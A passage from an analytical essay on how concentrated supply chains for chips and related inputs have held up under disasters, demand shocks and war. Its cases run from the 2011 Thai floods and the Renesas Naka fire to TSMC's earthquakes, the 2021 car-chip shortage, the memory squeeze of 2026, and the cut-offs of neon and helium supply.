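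The carmakers lost very different amounts of production. Toyota's three Thai assembly plants stayed dry but stopped for 42 days because parts ran out, and the company lost 240,000 cars worldwide. Honda lost 150,000. Nissan restarted after 29 days and lost 33,000, which Haraguchi and Lall attribute to its wider choice of suppliers and larger stocks. Nissan also had less production to lose because it made fewer cars in Thailand than Toyota did, but the difference in losses seems too large for that to explain all of it.

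All three premises of the brittleness argument held in Thailand. One flood stopped the plants, other plants could not replace the missing drives and chips soon enough, and stocks ran short. The second premise held only partly for drives, because supply continued at 70 percent of its normal level. The flood was also very large, with total losses of around $46 billion, so it is weaker evidence about what a small accident could do.

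Most companies rebuilt where they were. In a January 2012 survey of 50 flooded firms by Japan's trade promotion agency, 78 percent were staying in the same place and 16 percent were moving. Some of those that stayed could not afford to move.

### An earthquake and a fire at the same plant

Ten years later, a small accident did stop an important chip plant that an earthquake had already closed once. The plant, at Naka, north-east of Tokyo, belongs to the Japanese company Renesas and makes microcontrollers, small computers on a chip that run a car's engine, brakes or windows.

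The earthquake of 11 March 2011 damaged the building and machines at Renesas's Naka plant. Renesas then had about 40 percent of the world market for car microcontrollers, and Naka was one of its main plants. Carmakers had designed their electronics around particular Renesas chips, so they could not switch to another company's chips within months. Production restarted at the beginning of June, but supply did not return to its old level until the autumn. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry found that the shortage of microcontrollers held up car production in Japan and abroad. In May 2011, Thai car output was 25 percent lower than a year earlier.

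The earthquake also stopped about a quarter of the world's silicon wafer production, mostly at Shin-Etsu's plant in Shirakawa, which did not fully recover until the summer. Two Japanese companies made nearly all BT resin, a plastic in the boards on which many chips sit inside their packages. The larger one stopped production and returned to full output within about two months. Memory prices rose for a short time, but neither stoppage led to a long general shortage of chips. Other plants, including wafer plants owned by Shin-Etsu and its competitors, and chipmakers' stocks covered most of the gap in both materials.

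Renesas strengthened its buildings after 2011, which seems to have helped. When another strong earthquake struck in February 2021, the Naka plant stopped for only a few days. On 19 March, a plating machine caught fire on the floor that held the plant's most advanced production line, according to Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire* (2021). The machine's casing and tank had little resistance to heat, according to Evertiq's *It will take Renesas 100 days to get back on track* (2021). Firefighters put the fire out within five and a half hours.

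The 2021 fire at Renesas' chip plant burned only about a twentieth of the floor. But soot and corrosive smoke spread much further than the flames, and a chip line needs air almost free of dust. Renesas (2021) reported that as many as 1,600 people a day from equipment makers, builders and other partner companies helped with the repairs. Production restarted on 17 April, 29 days after the fire. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) reports that output returned to its old level on 24 June, after 97 days.

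The gap between those two dates is easy to overlook. If output rose evenly from nothing on day 29 to normal on day 97, the plant lost

29 + (97 − 29)/2 = 63 days of production

and more than half of that loss came after the restart. Customers waited longer still, since a wafer spends weeks in the fab and then needs packaging and testing. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Renesas was aiming for full shipments by early July. Companies often announce the date when a plant reopens, but buyers should care more about when it will be shipping normally.

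About two thirds of the burnt line's capacity was for car chips, according to Argus Media (2021), and Renesas had nearly a third of the world market for car microcontrollers. The company expected to lose about ¥17 billion ($156 million) in sales for each month without the line. It had trouble making replacements elsewhere because demand for chips was already high.

The Naka fire fits the definition of brittleness better than the Thai floods do. The plant lost two months of output because of a fault in one machine, no other source quickly replaced that output, and carmakers had hardly any chips in reserve because of that year's wider shortage. Because of the shortage, nobody can say exactly how many fewer cars were built as a result of the fire alone. With normal stocks and idle capacity at other foundries, the same fire might have done much less harm.

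### Taiwan's earthquakes

Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, and TSMC has a larger share of its market than Renesas or Western Digital ever had of theirs, but no earthquake there has caused a long shortage of leading-edge chips. The one that came closest, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake on 21 September 1999, struck the centre of the island and killed more than 2,400 people. Most of the fabs were then in Hsinchu, about 100 kilometres to the north. Their buildings survived, but damage to a switching station in central Taiwan blacked out the north of the island. Power took several days to return to the fabs, and TSMC needed about another week to approach normal output. Quartz furnace tubes had shattered, and many half-finished wafers were useless. Spot prices jumped for memory chips, which other firms in Hsinchu made.

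The fabs stopped in 1999 largely because they all depended on one part of the electricity grid. TSMC's plants kept power during both later earthquakes.

On 3 April 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck off Taiwan's east coast, the strongest in Taiwan for 25 years. TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day, according to a summary on the trading platform Moomoo of the company's filing. None of its EUV machines suffered damage. TSMC scrapped some wafers and lost about NT$3 billion, or roughly $90 million, which reduced its gross margin for the quarter by half a percentage point. These figures appear in The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Estimates TWD 127.7 Billion Damage from Taiwan Earthquake*, whose headline mislabels an amount in Korean won as Taiwanese dollars.

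An earthquake of only magnitude 6.4 on 21 January 2025 led TSMC to evacuate plants in central and southern Taiwan, including part of Fab 18, its main 3 nm site. Up to 20,000 wafers may have been affected (SemiMedia, *TSMC reports up to 20,000 wafers may be scrapped due to earthquake*, 2025). Production was back to normal within a few days (TrendForce, *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake*, 2025). TSMC (2025) found no structural damage but put its loss after insurance at NT$5.3 billion, about $161 million. If all 20,000 wafers were lost, that is about $8,000 each, which is plausible for unfinished wafers. The loss was less than 1 percent of the roughly $25 billion in revenue that TSMC expected that quarter.

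TSMC attributes its quick recoveries to preparation. Taiwanese chipmakers learned a good deal from 1999, and again from an earthquake near Tainan in 2016. The main changes were fairly simple engineering:

- Engineers bolt machines to the floor more firmly and put the most delicate ones on mounts that absorb some of the shaking.
- Newer fab buildings have dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers and reduce how far the structure sways.
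- Sensors detect the first, weaker waves of an earthquake and can stop machines and shut off dangerous gases a few seconds before the strong shaking arrives.
- Backup generators keep the air clean and the safety systems running if the grid fails.
- Staff practise evacuating, then inspect and restart the machines in a planned order, with spare parts and suppliers' engineers close at hand.

All of this makes the only source harder to stop, though it doesn't give customers a second one. The first premise of the brittleness argument therefore fails, at least for earthquakes like these. Ordinary inventories can cover a three-day stoppage even when one company makes nearly the whole supply.

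The two recent earthquakes don't show that TSMC could cope with any earthquake. The 2024 earthquake, at magnitude 7.2, released about sixteen times as much energy as the magnitude 6.4 earthquake of 2025. But the 2025 earthquake cost TSMC nearly twice as much, probably because it struck much closer to the fabs in Tainan. In 2024, the intensity in Tainan was only 4 on Taiwan's scale, which runs up to 7. An earthquake as strong as the first and as close as the second would be a much harder test, and TSMC's newest fabs have never been through one.

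### One storm, two shortages expected

In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the mountains of western North Carolina and stopped two highly concentrated sources of supply a short drive apart, allowing a nearly controlled comparison. The town of Spruce Pine produces up to 90 percent of the world's ultra-pure quartz, according to Mining Digital's *Hurricane Helene Blow for US Quartz Mining & Chip Supplies*. A factory in Marion owned by the medical company Baxter made about 60 percent of the intravenous (IV) fluids used in American hospitals.

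To make silicon wafers, manufacturers first melt very pure silicon in a quartz bowl, called a crucible, and slowly pull a single large crystal out of the melt. Impurities in the crucible can end up in the crystal, so the purity of the quartz matters. Russia, Brazil, India and China also have quartz, but none of it matches Spruce Pine's combination of purity and volume. After the storm, many commentators expected trouble for the chip industry.

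Hurricane Helene stopped both of Spruce Pine's high-purity quartz producers but did not significantly disrupt chip production. Sibelco, the Belgian company that is one of the two, found only minor damage and no harm to its finished stock, according to Bloomberg's *North Carolina Quartz Mine Owner Says Helene Damage Was Minimal* (2024). ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene* reported that Sibelco was producing and shipping again about two weeks after the storm. TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix and the German chipmaker Infineon expected no significant disruption because they had sufficient inventories, according to the market research firm Project Blue.

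Hospitals, by contrast, were rationing fluids and postponing operations within two weeks (McPhillips, *US hospitals strained by IV fluid supply limits*). Baxter raised output at its plants in other countries, but The Baltimore Banner reported that some customers could still get at most 60 percent of their usual orders. Other manufacturers moved from five-day weeks towards round-the-clock production, according to *Baxter IV Supply Chain Disruption Resources*, a page from SHEA, a society of hospital infection specialists. Officials also worried about panic buying. The Marion plant restarted its first line after about five weeks and took roughly four months to reach its old output.

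Baxter allotted fixed quantities of IV fluids to its customers, so the shortage affected treatment more than prices. Some hospitals gave patients sports drinks and similar fluids by mouth, according to CIDRAP's *IV fluid shortages worsened by Hurricane Helene likely to linger*. Some emergency patients were half as likely to receive IV fluids as before, according to a CNN report listed in the American Hospital Association's updates.

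One storm stopped the main source of each product, and other producers could not fully replace either source. For several reasons, the quartz stocks lasted until the source recovered, but stocks of the other product did not.

The quartz plants were stopped for a much shorter time, and they were much further up the supply chain from the final user. Quartz goes to a crucible maker, the crucible to a wafer maker and the wafer to a fab, and each of these companies normally has some stock. A missing shipment of quartz affects the fab only after the stocks in between have run down. A bag of fluid goes from the factory through a distributor to a hospital, which uses it almost at once. Fluids are also heavy, bulky and cheap, so hospitals have little reason to stockpile them, and some types were already scarce before the storm. Quartz is easier to store and does not expire.

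Helene damaged Baxter's plant much more than Sibelco's, so the comparison doesn't quite show that chipmakers were better prepared. They managed without new quartz for about two weeks, which is not a very demanding test. Their inventories might or might not have lasted if the quartz plants had been shut for four months, and none of the four companies said publicly how many weeks of inventory they had.

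### No leading-edge fab has been destroyed

Together, these cases suggest that recovery time predicts a shortage better than market share does. For the two Naka disasters, the table shows the market share of Renesas as a whole, and the plant's own share would be smaller.

| Event | Supply from the source | Time to full output | Serious shortage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai floods, hard drives, 2011 | 43% of world output | Six to nine months | Yes |
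| Earthquake at Naka, 2011 | About 40% of car microcontrollers | About six months | Yes |
| Fire at Naka, 2021 | Nearly a third of car microcontrollers | 97 days | Yes |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Most leading-edge chips | Three days | No |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | Most leading-edge chips | A few days | No |
| Helene, quartz, 2024 | Up to 90% of world output | Restart in two weeks, full output later | No |
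| Helene, IV fluids, 2024 | About 60% of US supply | About four months | Yes |

Disruptions at the sources with the largest market shares caused no serious shortage, but the one at the source with the smallest share in the table did. Seven cases are far too few to establish a statistical rule, and luck probably explains part of the pattern. A slightly stronger earthquake in January 2025 might have caused a serious shortage of TSMC's chips. Still, the cases are evidence against the idea that a very high market share is enough to make supply brittle.

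These cases are much weaker evidence about a disaster that destroys a leading-edge fab, because no such disaster has happened. In each case the buildings mostly stood, and engineers could clean, repair or replace what was inside. The burnt line at Naka used processes several generations old, and it still took more than three months to recover from a fire that damaged a small part of one floor.

A destroyed 3 nm fab would also need new EUV machines. Replacing 40 of them would take ASML's entire output for a year, leaving none for other chipmakers. Technicians would then have to install and adjust the machines, and the fab would have to raise its yield again.

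The recoveries also depended on help from outside. Partner companies sent Renesas 1,600 people a day, and Toshiba had a factory in the Philippines. Baxter had overseas plants and help from the American government, which MedPage Today's *IV Fluid Shortage Likely to Extend Into Early 2025* describes as acting almost immediately. TSMC had electricity, open ports and suppliers' engineers who could reach its fabs. A war or a blockade could take away all of these while also stopping the fabs, so TSMC's three-day recovery in April 2024 is almost no help in estimating how long recovery would take in that case.

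## Shortages in which no factory was lost

Between 2021 and mid-2023, carmakers failed to build about 13 million vehicles for lack of chips, while chip factories were making more chips than ever. The industry sold almost 100 billion chips in June 2021, a monthly record, according to comments the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) sent to the US government. A chip factory normally counts as full when its machines run 80 percent of the available time, because they need maintenance. In 2021, average machine use was above 95 percent at times.

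A cold spell shut fabs in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the Renesas fire followed in March, and Covid outbreaks later closed packaging plants in Malaysia. These stoppages made the shortage worse, but they cannot have started it, because carmakers were already idling production lines in January 2021, as the South China Morning Post reported at the time.

### How carmakers lost their place in the queue

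In the first months of the pandemic, car sales dropped by almost half in the United States and by up to 70 percent in China and 80 percent in Europe, according to the consulting firm McKinsey. Carmakers keep very little stock, and their parts suppliers feared being left with unsold chips, so they cancelled orders that foundries were due to fill in the first half of 2020, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Infobae (2021). Meanwhile, people working at home were buying computers and other gadgets, so the foundries sold the capacity to the companies making them.

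Car sales then recovered faster than the industry had expected. When the carmakers' suppliers tried to increase their orders in late 2020, the foundries had no spare capacity.

Carmakers had little power to get their place back. They buy from foundries only indirectly. A carmaker buys a brake controller from a parts company such as Bosch, which buys the chip from a designer such as NXP, which has TSMC make some of its chips. At the foundry, the carmaker's order is small compared with a phone company's. McKinsey found that car companies also tended to commit only a few weeks or months ahead, whereas electronics companies signed binding contracts for much longer periods. A foundry that supplies both has good reason to serve the electronics companies first.

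Before the pandemic, chips took three to four months to arrive after a customer ordered them. In 2021 and 2022 they took a year or longer, according to S&P Global Mobility, a firm that analyses the car industry. That seems a large change for fabs that had gone from nearly full to slightly fuller, but queues behave like this. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with customers arriving at random,

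average wait = time to serve one customer × u/(1 − u)

where u is the share of time the server is busy. The multiplier is 4 when u is 80 percent, 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. A fab schedules its work in advance and is far more complicated than this, so the numbers are only a guide. But McKinsey reports the same pattern in the industry, with lead times growing disproportionately once utilisation passes about 90 percent.

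Customers could not easily move production elsewhere. Moving a chip to another plant of the same manufacturer usually took six months, and switching to a different foundry took a year or more because engineers had to adapt the design to another process. Building new plants took even longer, so most of the record $148 billion that the industry planned to invest in 2021 could not increase the supply of chips for cars that year.

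The shortage faded in 2023 partly because demand shifted again. Demand for phones and computers fell, and some chipmakers moved the spare capacity to car chips.

### Ordering twice

A buyer who expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to order more than it needs. Suppose a foundry can make 100 chips a week, two customers each need 60, and the foundry divides its output in proportion to their orders.

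| Customer A orders | Customer B orders | A receives | B receives | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 120 |
| 120 | 60 | 67 | 33 | 180 |
| 120 | 120 | 50 | 50 | 240 |

If B is honest, A does better by doubling its order and has seven chips left over to store. B also does better by doubling, whatever A does. When both double, each receives what it would have got by being honest, but the foundry has orders for 240 chips a week when its customers need only 120. It can't tell how much new capacity to build. If it believes the orders, it may build a plant that stands idle once the shortage ends and customers cancel.

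Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, called this shortage gaming and listed it among four causes of the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in final sales become large swings in orders further up the supply chain. They argued that it results from rational decisions, so telling managers to be sensible will not stop it. Shortage gaming had happened in the chip industry before. According to *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply*, orders for memory chips soared after shortages in the 1980s, and the network equipment maker Cisco later wrote off more than $2 billion of stock.

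Most of the evidence for double ordering in 2021 comes from interested parties. Leonard (2021) reports in *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* that Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, spoke of allegations that some buyers were ordering two or three times what they needed. Suppliers complained that they could not see real demand, and buyers complained that suppliers had promised one quantity and then offered half.

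TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, found that more chips were going to customers than were coming out in phones, consoles and other products. He concluded that people were accumulating them "who-knows-where in the supply chain", according to Verdict, a business news site.

The industry association also reported that monthly sales of chips designed for cars had passed their 2018 record at some point in the year to August 2021, when carmakers were closing assembly lines. Stockpiling is one possible explanation, and new models also contain more chips than old ones. A carmaker that lacks one microcontroller can't finish a car with a surplus of another, so some of the chips sold were probably stored in warehouses because other parts had not arrived.

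### What the shortage cost

S&P Global Mobility estimates that a chip shortage kept carmakers from building more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, another 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. The 2021 loss equals about a tenth of the 94 million vehicles built worldwide in 2018. The firm compared carmakers' announcements with its own estimates of what they had planned to build, so the figures are too high if the plans were optimistic.

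A lower figure for 2021 is also widely used. In September, the consulting firm AlixPartners (2021) forecast that carmakers would lose production of 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue that year, about twice what it had forecast in May. The US Department of Commerce's *Analysis for CHIPS Act and BIA Briefing* later reported the 7.7 million as the actual loss. It also put the loss to the American economy at $240 billion, about 1 percent of GDP, and cited an estimate of more than $500 billion in lost revenue worldwide. The department was then asking Congress for more than $50 billion to subsidise chip factories, so it had a reason to choose large figures. The estimates also overlap, so adding them together would count some losses twice.

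Even so, the lost revenue was about 55 times the value of all the chips the unbuilt vehicles would have used, and only a few of those chips were missing. The loss was $210 billion over 7.7 million vehicles, or about $27,000 each, while an average car in 2020 contained about $500 worth of chips.

Some carmakers lost revenue but made more profit than before, because they put the chips they had into their most expensive models and cut discounts. Much of the loss therefore fell on people who paid more for a car or went without one, as it had on buyers of hard drives after the Thai floods.

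### The scarce chips were old

Carmakers were short of chips made on older processes, not leading-edge chips, though politicians often cited the shortage as a reason to bring leading-edge fabs home from Taiwan. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) lists the chips in shortest supply as microcontrollers made on 40 to 250 nm processes, analog chips (which handle power and radio signals, for example) made on 40 to 800 nm processes, and sensors and similar parts made on 65 to 180 nm processes. Processes below 10 nm accounted for about 2 percent of the world's capacity in 2021. Spreading Taiwan's leading-edge fabs over ten countries would not have eased the shortage of 180 nm chips.

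S&P Global Mobility notes that before the pandemic, shortages tended to involve one supplier or one type of component. This time, virtually all suppliers were short at once. Having three sources of a part protects a buyer if a fire destroys one of them, but not if all three have full order books. The shortage therefore does not show that concentrated production of older chips caused it.

Low investment is a better explanation. Older chips sell at low prices, and many are made on machines that were paid off long ago. A company that builds a new plant for the same chips has to recover its costs while matching those prices, so most investment goes to newer processes. In mid-2023, S&P Global Mobility still considered the lack of capacity for older chips unsolved.

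Concentration did matter for individual parts. A carmaker can have only one supplier of a microcontroller even when the market has many, as the stoppages at Renesas had shown.

### Washington asks where the chips went

By September 2021 the American government had spent months trying to find out how chipmakers were allocating their supply, and many companies had refused to say. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then published a list of questions, *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021).

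The bureau asked each chipmaker for the previous month's sales of the products with the longest backlogs, where it made and packaged them, and its three largest customers for them, with the share each one bought. It also asked chipmakers for their stocks of finished, unfinished and incoming products in days, their lead times before the pandemic and at the time of the request, and how they chose whom to supply when they could not supply everyone. It asked buyers what they had bought in 2019 and 2021, what they held in stock, how much they wanted over the next six months and how much they expected to get.

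Full answers would have let the bureau draw up a crude material balance for the whole industry, comparing the chips sold with those used or held in stock. If a chipmaker reported selling 10 million microcontrollers to a parts company, and the parts company reported using 6 million and holding 1 million, the other 3 million would have been unaccounted for. To match such reports, the bureau needed the names of the buyer and seller in each sale.

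The chipmakers would not name their customers. Lawmakers and executives in Taiwan and South Korea objected to the request, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Taiwan's government said it would support its companies against "unreasonable requests", Gadgets 360 (2021) reported. A source quoted by eeNews Analog feared that leaked data would make it easy for customers to play one chipmaker off against another. The Semiconductor Industry Association said that contracts often required its members to protect customers' identities, and that it would be extremely concerned if the government began to allocate chips.

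Replies were voluntary, but Raimondo threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president wide powers over industry. On 8 November, the day of the deadline, she said every major chipmaker had promised to comply. According to BNN Bloomberg, however, TSMC left out all customer-specific information and Samsung disclosed nothing about its customers. Samsung said it had consulted the department first, which suggests that officials had agreed to accept a reply without customer names. The bureau's promise not to publish confidential answers evidently did not persuade the two companies to share this information.

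More than 150 companies replied, including nearly every major chipmaker. In January 2022 the department announced that buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 days in 2021. It noted that if a foreign plant closed for two or three weeks, an American factory with three to five days of stock could have to stop production. By the measure used for Ford's suppliers, the time to survive was less than a week.

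The stock figure covers 160 products that buyers had named as the most difficult to obtain, as Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip* explains. Chips that are hard to get will usually be low in stock, so the figure exaggerates the fall for chips in general. It also does not rule out hoarding, since a company can have a year's supply of one chip and none of another. Finding hoarders was one of Raimondo's aims, but the published findings did not identify any.

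As an audit, the exercise produced a partial count of the chips being made and almost no information about who had them. Officials learned which processes were in short supply, that fabs were running at over 90 percent of capacity and that the main bottleneck was wafer production. They could not follow a chip from seller to buyer, and nobody visited a warehouse to check a reported stock. Officials could see less from the 150 questionnaires than TSMC's chairman could from his own sales records. The results also appeared four months after the questions, a long delay when factories were holding less than a week of supply.

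This suggests that even a handful of fabs may not voluntarily open their records to inspectors. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea withheld the information an auditor would need most, even though the United States is a close partner of both. Their refusal is weaker evidence about how they would respond to a compulsory audit. Since 2025, foundries have had to send the same bureau quarterly reports on certain advanced chips they ship for authorized designers. Companies will apparently provide some of the information they refused to give in 2021 if they can't sell the chips otherwise.

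### Memory goes to the data centres

In the next shortage, the scarce product did come from a concentrated industry. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make most DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and servers, and most HBM, which is a type of DRAM. When AI companies began ordering enormous quantities of HBM and server memory, the three companies shifted production to those products and away from memory for laptops and phones.

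A basic DRAM chip for laptops cost $27.50 in October 2026, its nineteenth monthly record in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). The run began in April 2025, so the helium shortage of 2026 cannot have started it.

The research firm Counterpoint estimates that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369 percent more than a year earlier, while shipments rose by only about 4 percent (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets*). By these estimates, the average price per unit of memory was about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier (4.69/1.04 ≈ 4.5).

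HBM accounts for perhaps a tenth of that DRAM revenue. Bernstein's estimates of HBM sales at Samsung and SK hynix in the same quarter add up to $16.3 billion, and Micron's sales would bring the total to perhaps $20 billion. HBM's share of silicon is larger than its share of revenue, because it takes more wafer area than ordinary memory of the same capacity. But AI data centres also need a great deal of ordinary server memory, and HBM alone can't explain the shortage.

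Phone and computer makers ran short of chips. The research firm IDC counted 22 percent fewer smartphones and 20 percent fewer personal computers shipped in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Those figures appear in *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a survey that the AI model Claude compiled from company results and market research. In November 2025 IDC expected smartphone shipments to fall by 0.9 percent in 2026, but by August it expected a fall of 16.7 percent. It also expects that phones under $100, a market of 171 million devices, will never be profitable again, so some of the poorest buyers may lose the most. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reported that graphics cards for home computers also became more expensive.

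Total shipments of memory rose while shipments of phones and computers fell by a fifth. This could happen without a plant failing because other buyers bought the memory.

By late 2026 prices were rising more slowly, but supply was not getting easier. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. This probably describes the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts, such as companies that assemble memory modules for shops, because no maker has announced cuts to total production on that scale. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that those companies had already received notices about supply in September.

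Samsung has said the shortage could last until 2028 (Amir, 2026, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*), and SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. These dates are plausible because the first large new plants, Micron's in Idaho and SK hynix's in Yongin, are not due to add much output until mid-2027 or later. However, both Samsung and SK hynix benefit if customers believe the forecasts and sign long contracts now.

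### Who decides who gets the chips

When chips are scarce and suppliers are few, the suppliers' sales departments decide which customers go without. In early 2021 TSMC said it was fully booked but was still reallocating wafers to the car industry, according to an EE Times article reposted by SVMI. Those wafers had to come from other customers. Liu later said that TSMC had redirected chips to the customers who really needed them. TSMC was therefore judging whose need was real, and nobody outside the company had the data to check whether it judged well.

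Memory makers have mostly allocated supply through contracts. SK hynix's long-term agreements with 14 large customers cover more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Hetzscholdt's survey. TrendForce reports that such agreements increasingly include minimum prices, fixed volumes and payment in advance. These terms discourage double ordering fairly well, because a buyer who has paid for chips can't cancel the order for free. They also favour companies that can pay years ahead, which a cloud company can do much more easily than a maker of cheap phones. Samsung's own phone and appliance business lost money in the third quarter while its chip business made record profits.

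More suppliers would probably have made the memory shortage shorter. In a market of 100 units sold at a price of 1, a new plant might add 5 units and lower the price to 0.9. If a company that sells 40 units builds the plant, its revenue rises from 40 to 40.5. If a company that sells 5 units builds it, its revenue rises from 5 to 9, a gain eight times as large. A large company therefore has less reason to expand, even if it never discusses prices with its rivals. China's CXMT, which had 9.5 percent of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, is the closest to such a small competitor, though it mainly competes in ordinary memory.

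Even if six smaller companies had made the world's memory, they would have sold to the highest bidder, and AI companies would still have outbid phone makers. Prices might have risen threefold instead of four and a half times, and phone makers would have lost less. The older chips that carmakers needed in 2021 came from many suppliers, but those suppliers had not kept spare plants ready for a surge in demand, because an idle fab costs its owner money however many competitors the owner has.

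Stocks would have helped the carmakers more. When a plant with 90 percent of supply stops, 40 days of stock last about 44 days. When every plant is running but supply is 10 percent below demand, the same stock lasts 400 days, long enough to redesign a part for another foundry. Five days of stock would last only 50 days. Companies have to build the stock before a shortage, because building it during one takes chips that other buyers need immediately.

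## Inputs cut off by war: neon in 2022 and helium in 2026

Car plants stopped in 2021 because they had almost no chips in stock. Chip plants also depend on stocks, including stocks of gases such as neon and helium. War cut off a large share of the world's neon supply in 2022 and of its helium supply in 2026. Both times, analysts warned that chip plants might soon have to stop, but no large chipmaker has reported stopping one as a result.

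### Neon from Odesa and Mariupol

Deep-ultraviolet lithography machines print most of the layers on even the newest chips. Their lasers use a gas mixture that is more than 95 percent neon. An electric discharge makes argon and fluorine in the mixture combine briefly, and they emit ultraviolet light as they separate. The fluorine gradually reacts with the inside of the laser, so the gas has to be replaced regularly. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines make their light from tin, without neon.

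Neon comes from the air. Large steelworks separate air to get oxygen, and some also collect crude neon. Before 2022, much of it came from Russian steelworks, and two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified it for chipmakers. Both stopped production when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

Reuters calculated in March 2022 that Ingas and Cryoin had made 45 to 54 percent of the world's chip-grade neon. The estimate is easy to check. Ingas produced 15,000 to 20,000 cubic metres a month and sold about three quarters of it to the chip industry, while Cryoin produced 10,000 to 15,000. The research firm Techcet put chipmakers' total use in 2021 at about 540 tonnes, which is roughly 600,000 cubic metres, or 50,000 a month. The two companies' share was therefore between 42 and 60 percent. "About half" is a fair summary, though it relies on the companies' own figures.

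In China, the price of neon rose from 400 yuan per cubic metre in October 2021 to more than 1,600 by late February 2022, when the Ukrainian plants had only just closed.

Neon prices had already risen about 600 percent around the time Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, according to the US International Trade Commission, and the industry responded partly by using less neon. The two main makers of lithography lasers, Cymer and Gigaphoton, changed how their lasers refill and offered equipment to clean and reuse the gas. Gas companies added neon production outside Ukraine, and chipmakers signed contracts with more suppliers. By early 2022, Cymer's owner, ASML, got less than a fifth of its neon from Ukraine.

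Stocks gave other companies time to adjust, and these stocks ran down slowly because about half the world's neon supply was still available. In South Korea, the steelmaker POSCO had begun producing neon shortly before the invasion, and SK hynix said in October 2022 that Korean neon already met 40 percent of its needs. Chinese producers sold more as well. Demand for phone and computer chips also happened to weaken during 2022, so fabs began to need less gas.

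### A gas that boils away

On 28 February 2026, at the start of a war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones and missiles struck Ras Laffan, where Qatar liquefies natural gas for export. Qatar extracts helium from the same gas, so its helium production also stopped when state-owned QatarEnergy shut the site two days later. Qatar had produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, or 33 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. The Strait of Hormuz, Qatar's only sea route for exports, was effectively closed to Western shipping.

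The war damage accounts for only a small part of the lost supply. QatarEnergy announced that it would cut yearly helium exports by 14 percent, or about 9 million cubic metres, because of the damage. That is less than 5 percent of world production. Most of the rest of the lost supply could return once the undamaged plant restarts and ships can pass through the strait.

Fabs use helium mainly to remove heat. Etching takes place in a near-vacuum, so there is no air to cool the wafer. As TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) explains, the etching machine feeds helium into the gap between the wafer and its holder, which keeps the wafer from overheating or warping. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as air and does not react with anything in the machine. Engineers also use it to carry reactive chemicals to the wafer when they deposit thin films, and to find leaks in vacuum chambers,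 since its atoms pass through holes that stop other gases.

Neon could replace helium in some uses, but the physicist Moses Chan thinks it might cost 10,000 times as much, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). That estimate looks far too high, since helium cost about $18 per cubic metre ($500 per thousand cubic feet) before the war and neon cost about $60 per cubic metre in China in late 2021. Volume is a bigger obstacle, because the chip industry used only about 600,000 cubic metres of neon in 2021, and the world produces more than 300 times that volume of helium.

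Helium is hard to store because it stays liquid only within about four degrees of absolute zero. Heat slowly leaks into even a well-insulated tank and boils the helium off, so suppliers usually have to deliver it within 45 days of liquefying it. Richard Brook, who runs a helium consultancy, told the New York Times that chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply. Roughly 200 of the insulated containers used to ship helium were reportedly stuck near the Strait of Hormuz, which probably made it harder to ship helium from other countries too.

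Some chipmakers reported much larger stocks. TrendForce cites press reports that TSMC had more than two months' supply and that Samsung and SK hynix had about six months'. These companies may have counted compressed gas, which keeps much longer than liquid, or helium that suppliers held for them elsewhere.

Neon is a byproduct of steelworks and helium is a byproduct of liquefying natural gas, so high prices don't bring much new supply quickly. Producers will not make more steel or liquefy more gas just to sell the extra neon or helium. To replace Qatar's share, all other helium producers would have had to raise their output by about half (63/127).

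### How much helium Taiwan bought from Qatar

Sources generally agree that South Korea took 64.7 percent of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025, but they disagree widely about Taiwan. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese site TechNews, puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium supply at about 30 percent, with another 30 percent from the United States. *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) describes Taiwan as being as dependent on Qatar as South Korea is, which would mean about two thirds. The highest figure comes from *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026), which reports that nearly 88 percent of Taiwan's "rare-gas imports" came from Qatar in 2025.

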